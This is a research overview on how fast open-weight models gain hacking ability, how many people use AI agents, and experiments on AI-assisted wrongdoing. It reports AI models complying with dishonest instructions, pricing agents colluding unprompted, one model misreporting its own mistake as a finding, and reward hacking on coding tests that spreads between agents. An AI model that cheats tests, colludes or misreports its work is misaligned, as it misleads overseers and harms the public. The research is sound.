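Open models may also be closer to closed ones than the tests suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and expects that it slightly underestimated them as a result. Someone who has the weights can also keep training the model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that teaches a finished base model particular skills. Most criminals couldn't do this as well as Z.ai, but a government might be able to.

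Low prices also let an attacker try more often. K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At GLM-5.2's price of \$46 a run, 22 attempts would cost about \$1,000. The estimate is very rough, since one success in ten runs could come from a true rate of under 1% or over 40%. On a real network, the early failures might also alert defenders.

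Downloadable models seem to trail closed ones by six to ten months on demanding work that developers haven't trained them for, and by about four months on skills that public benchmarks cover well.

### Why open models stay so close

Open-weight developers have kept up with much less computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the general index.

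A developer can save computation by distilling a stronger model, but only once it has access to that model, so distillation tends to produce models that are close behind but not ahead. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that K3's poor exploit results support the charge. Those results are weak evidence, since a developer that had fewer chips or trained less on exploits could easily get the same ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) prefers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success: the company is very good at its work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone.

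The lag also depends on a handful of companies choosing to publish their weights. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launching it as a service. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, at first giving it only to selected security partners. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own service. If all the leading open-weight developers kept their new models on their own services, the lag would grow by a month every month, even if those models kept improving. A single company that published its weights anyway could reverse most of that growth, as Meta showed with Llama 3.1. Limits on access to chips could slow all the open-weight developers, though smaller training budgets have not kept them far behind so far.

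### What keeping one model closed achieves

A single company can delay the spread of a model's abilities by withholding the model, but can't prevent it. Even if Anthropic had never let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, other developers could have learned from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, though worse on ExploitBench. Other developers would probably also have found many of the same methods on their own a few months later.

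Restricting American models seems to slow the spread of dangerous abilities, even without a plan for comparable open models. Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls, disagree, arguing that restrictions have no such effect unless there is also a plan for open models, according to SecureWorld. But if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, anyone could have used it to write browser exploits that same week, and K3 still couldn't do that in July. The delay is worth little unless defenders use it to fix their systems before a comparable open model arrives.

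In December, AISI reported on a simulated network called Zero Energy, which had modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as \$168 and median time as about 15 hours. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a head start. If open models match this ability four to ten months after December, anyone could download it between April and October 2027. The slow progress on April's hardest abilities makes the later months more likely.

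## Who uses AI agents now

Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. For late 2025 alone, published figures for American workplaces range from 18% to 78%. Most surveys also cover AI in general, so they count people who ask a chatbot for a recipe together with people whose agents work all day.

### Why the surveys disagree

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compared three surveys. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and about 18% said yes at the end of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, about 41% of the workforce reported using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) at work. Based on executives' answers to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

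All three could be right. Suppose an economy has one firm with 900 employees and nine firms with ten employees each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

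Firm size explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. Differences in the questions and in who answered them probably explain much of the rest.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect how much AI use it finds. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a factory that used a chatbot only for emails could reasonably answer no. When the bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose from under 5% to over 12%. Allen suggests that firms may still take the question to mean substantial use. About a tenth of respondents didn't know whether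 their firm used AI, and senior executives may feel some pressure to say that theirs does.

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census survey from June 2025. The survey counted anyone whose household included a user, so the figure may overstate how many individuals have used them. The number of individual users is the most relevant for misuse.

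### How common AI use was in 2026

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

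By May 2026, 62% of American adults said they used generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Of the surveys of use at work, one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall, while the Real-Time Population Survey and Gallup show continued growth. In February, Gallup found that 50% of 23,717 employees used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, and that 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

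In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who study the Real-Time Population Survey, compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, starting from each technology's first mass-market product. People adopted generative AI faster overall than either of the others, but its use at work spread only about as fast as the PC's. PCs were expensive in the 1980s, so the comparison partly reflects price.

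For a later paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used AI, but no more than 70% of the people who do any given task used AI for it. Experienced users applied it to more tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people first learn AI for something with an obvious benefit and then try it elsewhere. If so, use should deepen without any new technology.

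Surveys agree much better on whether people use AI than on how often. In February 2026, 49% of adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they used chatbots. In a March poll for Epoch AI by Ipsos (2026), 50% said they had used an AI service in the past week. But 24% of Pew's respondents said they were daily users, while only 8% of Ipsos's respondents said they had used AI on six or seven days that week. Pew asked how often people usually used AI, while Ipsos asked them to count the days in one week, and people probably overstate their usual frequency when they aren't asked to count.

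YouGov (2026) counted voice assistants and recommendation systems as AI, and its article on the results mistakenly describes the 81% who had ever used AI as daily users. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from a trade association for technology companies.

| Survey | Date (2026) | Any use among US adults | Daily or nearly daily use |
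|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 49% (chatbots) | 24% |
| Ipsos | March | 50% (past week) | 8% (six or seven days) |
| YouGov | April | 81% (ever, any kind of AI) | 18% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May | 62% | about 15% |
| Wham | November | 75% (ever) | 30% |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend. But within the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The March poll had a margin of error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The highest answer option in the October questionnaire is "5 or more days", so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones (Epoch AI, 2026, *Polling on AI usage*).

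Use also varies with age and income. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the household survey that USAFacts describes, the rate ranged from 40% in households earning under \$25,000 to 77% in those earning \$150,000 or more.

### How many of these people use agents

Far fewer people used AI agents than typed prompts to AI, at least in early 2026. In the March poll by Ipsos, 9% of people who had used AI in the past week had ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks", while 75% had typed a question or prompt. Half of adults had used AI that week, so the 9% amounts to between 4% and 5% of all adults, or about 12 million people. The true figure could be higher, because some people use an agent inside their browser or office software without thinking of it as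 one.

In a July poll of 1,103 employed adults (Ipsos, 2026), Epoch AI asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often data analysis (7%). A chatbot can do some of this work, so the poll doesn't measure how many workers use agents, but it suggests that many already use AI in place of another person.

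The largest study of what people do with a general-purpose agent is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). It uses logs from one product, Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can send emails, edit documents and make purchases. The data cover millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025. The researchers counted a query as agentic if the assistant acted on a website for the user instead of just answering a question. They classified the agentic queries of 100,000 randomly chosen agent users by purpose, and classified the occupations of another 100,000 Comet users.

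Perplexity opened its Comet browser in stages, first to subscribers paying \$200 a month and people from a waiting list, then to \$20 subscribers and students, and on 2 October to everyone. The last three of the fifteen weeks account for 60% of the agent's adopters and half of its queries. But the earliest users were twice as likely to try the agent as those who joined in October, and made nine times as many agentic queries each. They had used the browser for longer, and many were paying \$200 a month, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to enthusiasm.

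Adoption was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. People in digital technology made up 28% of adopters. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they made up over 70%.

People used the agent mostly for everyday tasks. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of queries, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. Personal settings produced 55% of queries, professional settings 30% and education 16%. Over time, people moved away from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers.

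These results describe people who chose to install a new browser, and five of the study's six authors worked for Perplexity. They are still better evidence of what people delegate than a survey would be, because the logs don't depend on users' memories or on their idea of what an agent is.

### The consumer agents of late 2026

The March poll and the Comet logs both predate the consumer agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, the Singaporean news outlet CNA reported in October in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is about 3% of adults in the two countries, though some of those people will have opened an account and never gone back.

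OpenAI's Dots reached the \$20-a-month plan only in December. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users worldwide, but in a March Ipsos poll only 4% of American adults paid for it themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. Some of these subscribers have a cheaper plan that doesn't include Dots. A reasonable guess is that, as of December, 5% to 10% of American adults have used an agent and considerably fewer use one regularly.

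The best models don't cost consumers much more than ordinary ones. In September, OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in its \$20 plan, while Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.1 only on plans starting at \$100, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Developers can get low-end models for even less. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta charges \$0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model that does the repetitive steps of a job planned by a larger model.

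At these prices, trust may matter more than cost. In April, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how much they would let an AI agent spend without their final approval. Fifty-six percent wouldn't let one shop for them at all, and another 24% wanted to approve every purchase. Only 10% would let it spend more than \$25 on its own. Among people who had used AI to find recipes, 34% ruled out shopping by agent. Using AI may have made them more confident in it, or they may have been more open to it to begin with.

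Most people in the poll answered before they had seen such a product. Dots ask for confirmation of every payment, which should satisfy the 24%. Shopping queries in the Comet logs more often involved looking for products than paying for them, so an agent can be useful to someone who would never give it a credit card.

### What holds use back

Many people distrust AI. Only 14% of respondents in the survey that USAFacts describes trusted information from AI, and most adults in Pew's survey thought AI would put their personal information at risk. Firms have further reasons to adopt agents slowly, including the cost of reorganising and the fear of being sued. Even for willing users, the best agents still can't finish many jobs.

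Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each model by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round of this test, the November trial, in which newer models also fell short.

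An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because someone has to check for its mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models. Noticing a mistake like that can take nearly as much skill as running the experiment.

However, the test is stricter than it looks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the work.

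Agents also fail at most freelance projects, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Part of the gain came from better scaffolding.

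A simple calculation shows why low success rates discourage use even when the agent itself is free. Suppose a job takes a person $T$ minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes $c$ minutes, and the attempt is usable with probability $p$. If a failed attempt is worthless, the person spends $c + (1-p)T$ minutes on average. Using the agent saves time only if

$$c < pT.$$

For a one-hour job, an agent with a 2.5% success rate is worth using only if checking its work takes less than a minute and a half. At 15.8%, the limit is about nine and a half minutes. A client who needs twenty minutes to check an architectural drawing would still be better off without the agent. The limit hardly matters to a scammer sending thousands of messages, because the replies show which ones worked.

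A more intelligent model may not fix the problem if it misunderstands the request. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. People who post about a new model are not a random sample, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

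### Adoption forecasts and their record

Most forecasts about agents are too vague to check. Yang and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for agentic AI will grow from \$8 billion in 2025 to \$199 billion in 2034, but whether it proves correct will depend on which products count as agentic.

The Census Bureau's survey provides a better test, because it asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be, and by the end of June roughly that share were. From November 2025 to January 2026, under the new wording, 18% of firms were using AI and 22% expected to be within six months. By 3 May 2026 the rate had reached 19.8%, only about half the predicted growth, though the six months had not yet ended for firms that answered in December or January. Two forecasts are a short record, but they suggest that firms' plans are a decent guide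 to the next six months, if perhaps slightly optimistic.

Executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 expected surprisingly little growth in AI adoption over the next three years. Only a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In most of the countries, executives expected generative AI adoption to fall. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2029, and they cover only whether a firm uses AI, not how much.

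Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had an agent copy an article from Google Docs to two websites. It transferred part of the text but had serious trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave a 10% chance that an agent would manage the whole job by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The end of 2026 is weeks away. Success by then would be mild evidence that Ho was too pessimistic, but it wouldn't show how many people use agents for such work.

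The supply of chips limits how many AI agents can run at once. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using leading models, or almost 2 billion using a cheap one. Running nonstop, the leading-model agents would supply as many hours of work as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, though demand may not reach that level.

### Users whom the data miss

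Employers have no logs of work done with AI tools that employees get for themselves, though the employees aren't necessarily hiding it. In the March Ipsos poll, half of the people who used AI for work relied only on a personal subscription or a free service, and another 11% used both personal and employer-provided tools. Allen thinks this "shadow AI" no longer explains much of the difference between surveys, since so many executives now report that their firms use AI.

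Surveys of individuals also mostly overlook open-weight models. The March questionnaire listed services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek but had no option for a model running on the respondent's own computer. In October, Epoch AI defined an AI service as a consumer-facing product, so a person who runs agents on a downloaded model could truthfully report no use. That person would also not appear in the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity.

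Wrongdoers would be hard to find in a poll even if they answered honestly. Suppose one American adult in 10,000, or about 27,000 people, uses agents for fraud. A poll of 2,000 adults would have an 82% chance of including none of them. A poll of that size that found no fraudsters would show only, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 400,000 nationwide.

Logs can cover far more people than a poll, but they record what people did and rarely show why. Bick and colleagues found that researchers who sort chats into work tasks put too many in generic categories, because the text usually doesn't show the user's occupation. In one dataset, for example, over 15% of ChatGPT conversations counted as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers.

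Users' intentions are at least as hard to see. The categories that Yang and colleagues used for Comet include registering accounts, creating social media posts and sending messages. These are normal activities, but they are also most of what a person needs to run a network of fake accounts. The study has no category for misuse, so a fake-account campaign on Comet would have appeared in the results as a little more account management and social media activity.

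## What experiments show about harmful coordination

Usage logs rarely show what people intended, so researchers who study misuse often run experiments that give people or agents a reason to cheat. In these experiments, AI agents carried out dishonest instructions that many people refused, and agents working for competing firms colluded without being told to. The experiments had no police, security staff or suspicious partners, so it is much less certain how agents would change crime outside the laboratory.

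### Why organising harm has been hard

Someone who needs accomplices has to find them, pay them, trust them with the plan and hope that they keep quiet. Suppose each person the organiser approaches agrees with probability $a$, reports the approach with probability $r$, and otherwise declines and says nothing. The chance of recruiting $n$ accomplices before anyone reports is

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+r}\right)^n.$$

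If half of the people an organiser approaches would agree to join a scheme and one in twenty would report it (both figures are invented), the organiser has a 91% chance of recruiting one accomplice before anyone reports the scheme, but only a 39% chance of recruiting ten. If each of the ten then has a 5% chance of informing during the scheme, the chance that nobody ever reports it drops to 23%.

Accomplices may also cheat one another. Economists have studied this closely in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model in which two sellers agree on a high price and go back to competing for good if either undercuts the other. Let $\pi_c$ be a seller's profit per period under the agreement, $\pi_d$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi_*$ its profit under ordinary competition.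 A seller that values next period's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this period's will keep to the agreement only if

$$\frac{\pi_c}{1-\delta} \ge \pi_d + \frac{\delta\,\pi_*}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{\pi_d-\pi_c}{\pi_d-\pi_*}.$$

Suppose two sellers agree to keep prices high. Each earns 10 per period while the deal holds, 15 in a period when it cheats, and 6 per period after the deal collapses. The deal lasts only if $\delta$, the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.56, so an impatient seller breaks it. The deal is also fragile if one seller can't see what the other charges, because it can't punish cheating that it doesn't notice. A fraud ring has much the same problem whenever one member could leave with the money.

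Agents could lower these barriers in three ways. A wrongdoer could use agents in place of accomplices. People already willing to take part could use agents to find each other and agree on terms more easily. Agents with different owners could also collude on their own. Experiments have directly tested agents as accomplices and as colluders, but only economic theory and some evidence from lawful markets suggest that agents would make search and bargaining easier for wrongdoers.

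### Agents in place of accomplices

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured cheating with a die. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. Someone who always reported a 6 earned 60 cents, about 25 more than an honest person would earn on average.

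In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The less explicit they had to be with the machine, the more they cheated:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

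A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Some participants may have thought of the dial as a setting rather than a request to lie, although changing the dial's labels made no difference.

The third study matters more to the question of accomplices because it compared machines with people. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people. Another 975 participants then acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions.

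When the instructions told them to cheat on every roll, many of the human agents refused and reported honestly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 complied 79%. The gap between people and machines remained when the researchers swapped the two groups' instructions, so the wording doesn't explain it.

This is good evidence that using a machine can spare an organiser the problem of accomplices who refuse. But the lie was worth only 25 cents, and an agent that misreports a die roll might still refuse to empty someone's bank account. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less willing to comply.

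Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A general statement about fairness deterred less. The developer of a closed model could add such bans automatically but would need one for every kind of dishonesty, and Köbis and colleagues call this approach the hardest to scale. Someone who wants a downloaded model to lie can leave the ban out.

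Some accomplices are valuable for their skills, such as writing software exploits. In Epoch AI's October result with Firefox, each working exploit cost roughly \$1,000. An attacker who can pay that has one fewer specialist to recruit and trust, but still has to reach victims, avoid detection and turn the access into money.

### Agents as persuaders

Influence campaigns have always needed a lot of labour to write messages and answer replies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this work as well as skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

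| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even then, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

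The AI's persuasive advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a campaign that doesn't care about the truth may lose little persuasiveness by making things up.

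In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also reports sizeable effects on behaviour. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, nobody in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was asked to break a law or risk prison, as someone being recruited for a crime would be.

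In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions much closer to ordinary life and found a much smaller effect. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

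Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-way question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

The two studies are compatible, because an AI can be very persuasive when someone spends 15 minutes with it, but most people won't spend that long. Much of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

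Lawful campaigns suggest how many people will talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one firm working for American Democrats sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters. If every conversation had moved opinion by the full 21 points, about 7,400 people would have changed their answer. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 1,100 would still hold the new view months later. That could decide a close local election, but it is a small effect for 3 million messages.

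Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world, because there is no sign of it in real politics. Foreign campaigns did struggle to reach real voters before the American midterm elections, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. But researchers would have trouble detecting an effect of a point or two in an election even if it existed.

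Average effects are also the wrong measure for some crimes. A scammer needs only the few people who respond strongly, whereas a political campaign has to influence many people slightly. None of these experiments measured how many people respond that strongly.

A short warning may help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning about AI's persuasive power in two studies with 3,208 people and found that it helped. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, so the warning may work because it draws attention to the intent to persuade. A covert operator won't give that warning, so a school, platform or government would have to.

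### Cheaper search and bargaining

Agents might also help people who already want to work together. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as those of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others keep to them. Economists call these transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could do most of this work very cheaply. An agent can contact many sellers at once, examine thousands of possible partners where a person would look at a handful, and monitor a deal after both sides agree to it.

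Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make some activities worthwhile that nobody would have attempted before. The same could happen with crime. Suppose a joint fraud would bring in \$10,000. Finding partners takes \$4,000 worth of effort, agreeing on terms \$2,000, and checking that everyone does their part \$3,000. The members also count the risk of betrayal as a \$5,000 cost. The total is \$14,000, so the fraud isn't worth attempting. If agents cut the first three costs by 90%, the total falls to \$5,900 and the fraud becomes profitable. But if the members count the risk of betrayal as a \$12,000 cost, no saving on the other costs will make the fraud worthwhile.

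For serious crimes, that risk is probably the biggest obstacle to working together, and agents don't obviously reduce it. Criminals mostly can't sue each other or check each other's identity, as lawful partners can. Agents could help a little by hiding who is behind a transaction, which Shahidi and colleagues point out is one reason to use any intermediary. But hidden identities also make it harder for a criminal to tell whether a partner is a police officer.

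Making it easier to search for accomplices can even hurt the organiser. If 1% of people would report an approach, a person who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of reaching at least one of them, and a person whose agent sends 1,000 is almost certain to. Shahidi and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in the job market, where applying has become so easy that employers are flooded with applications. A criminal forum full of automated offers might be just as hard to use.

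The evidence that agents can do this kind of work comes from lawful settings. Shahidi and colleagues, who don't discuss criminals, cite a large study in which job seekers had better outcomes after interviews with an AI than with people. Experimenters could test the idea fairly harmlessly, for example by letting players in a die-roll game use agents to find partners for a joint lie. Köbis and colleagues supplied the agents in their experiments, so nobody had to look for a partner.

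### Agents that collude without instructions

Agents can also harm others together when none of their owners intended it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and the demand for its own product. Each agent had plain-language instructions to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion to cooperate and no mention that the rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

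Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but under the first, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues stopped a session partway, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let the session continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that worry about price wars helped keep prices up. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main result also holds for the newer GPT-5.2 and that agents behave similarly in auctions.

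Keppo and colleagues also found collusion with other models. They confirmed their main findings with GPT-5-mini, and found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. In their main experiments they used DeepSeek-R1 and varied how alike the agents were:

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
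| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The pattern mostly fits cartel theory. Impatience and poor information weakened collusion, which nearly disappeared with five sellers. The figure for three sellers looks odd, but the competitive price is usually lower with three sellers than with two, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it.

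Pairing a language model with an older pricing program that learns by trial and error kept prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that high prices survive when firms use different pricing agents, so the studies disagree about how much a variety of software protects against high prices. Real firms do use a variety of software. Keppo and colleagues cite field research on earlier pricing algorithms in which margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted one.

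The pricing experiments are direct evidence that AI agents can coordinate against the public without conspiring, but not that they would join a conspiracy. A high price served each agent's stated goal, and the agents needed only to notice that undercutting would start a price war. The experiments didn't test how agents divide up tasks or rely on strangers, and hacking a hospital together would require both.

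### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents respond to bad behaviour by other agents. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task honestly.

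In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Whether a cheat was marked as accepted or rejected made a difference, but rejection gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

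Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy accepted cheats. They may treat the acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. The cheat also shows them a method that works. Permission clearly plays some part, because a single sentence saying that code passing the tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat with no example to copy. Agents also copied rejected cheats, presumably because they had learned the method.

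Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison probably overstates contagion somewhat, because some problems make cheating more tempting for every agent in the network.

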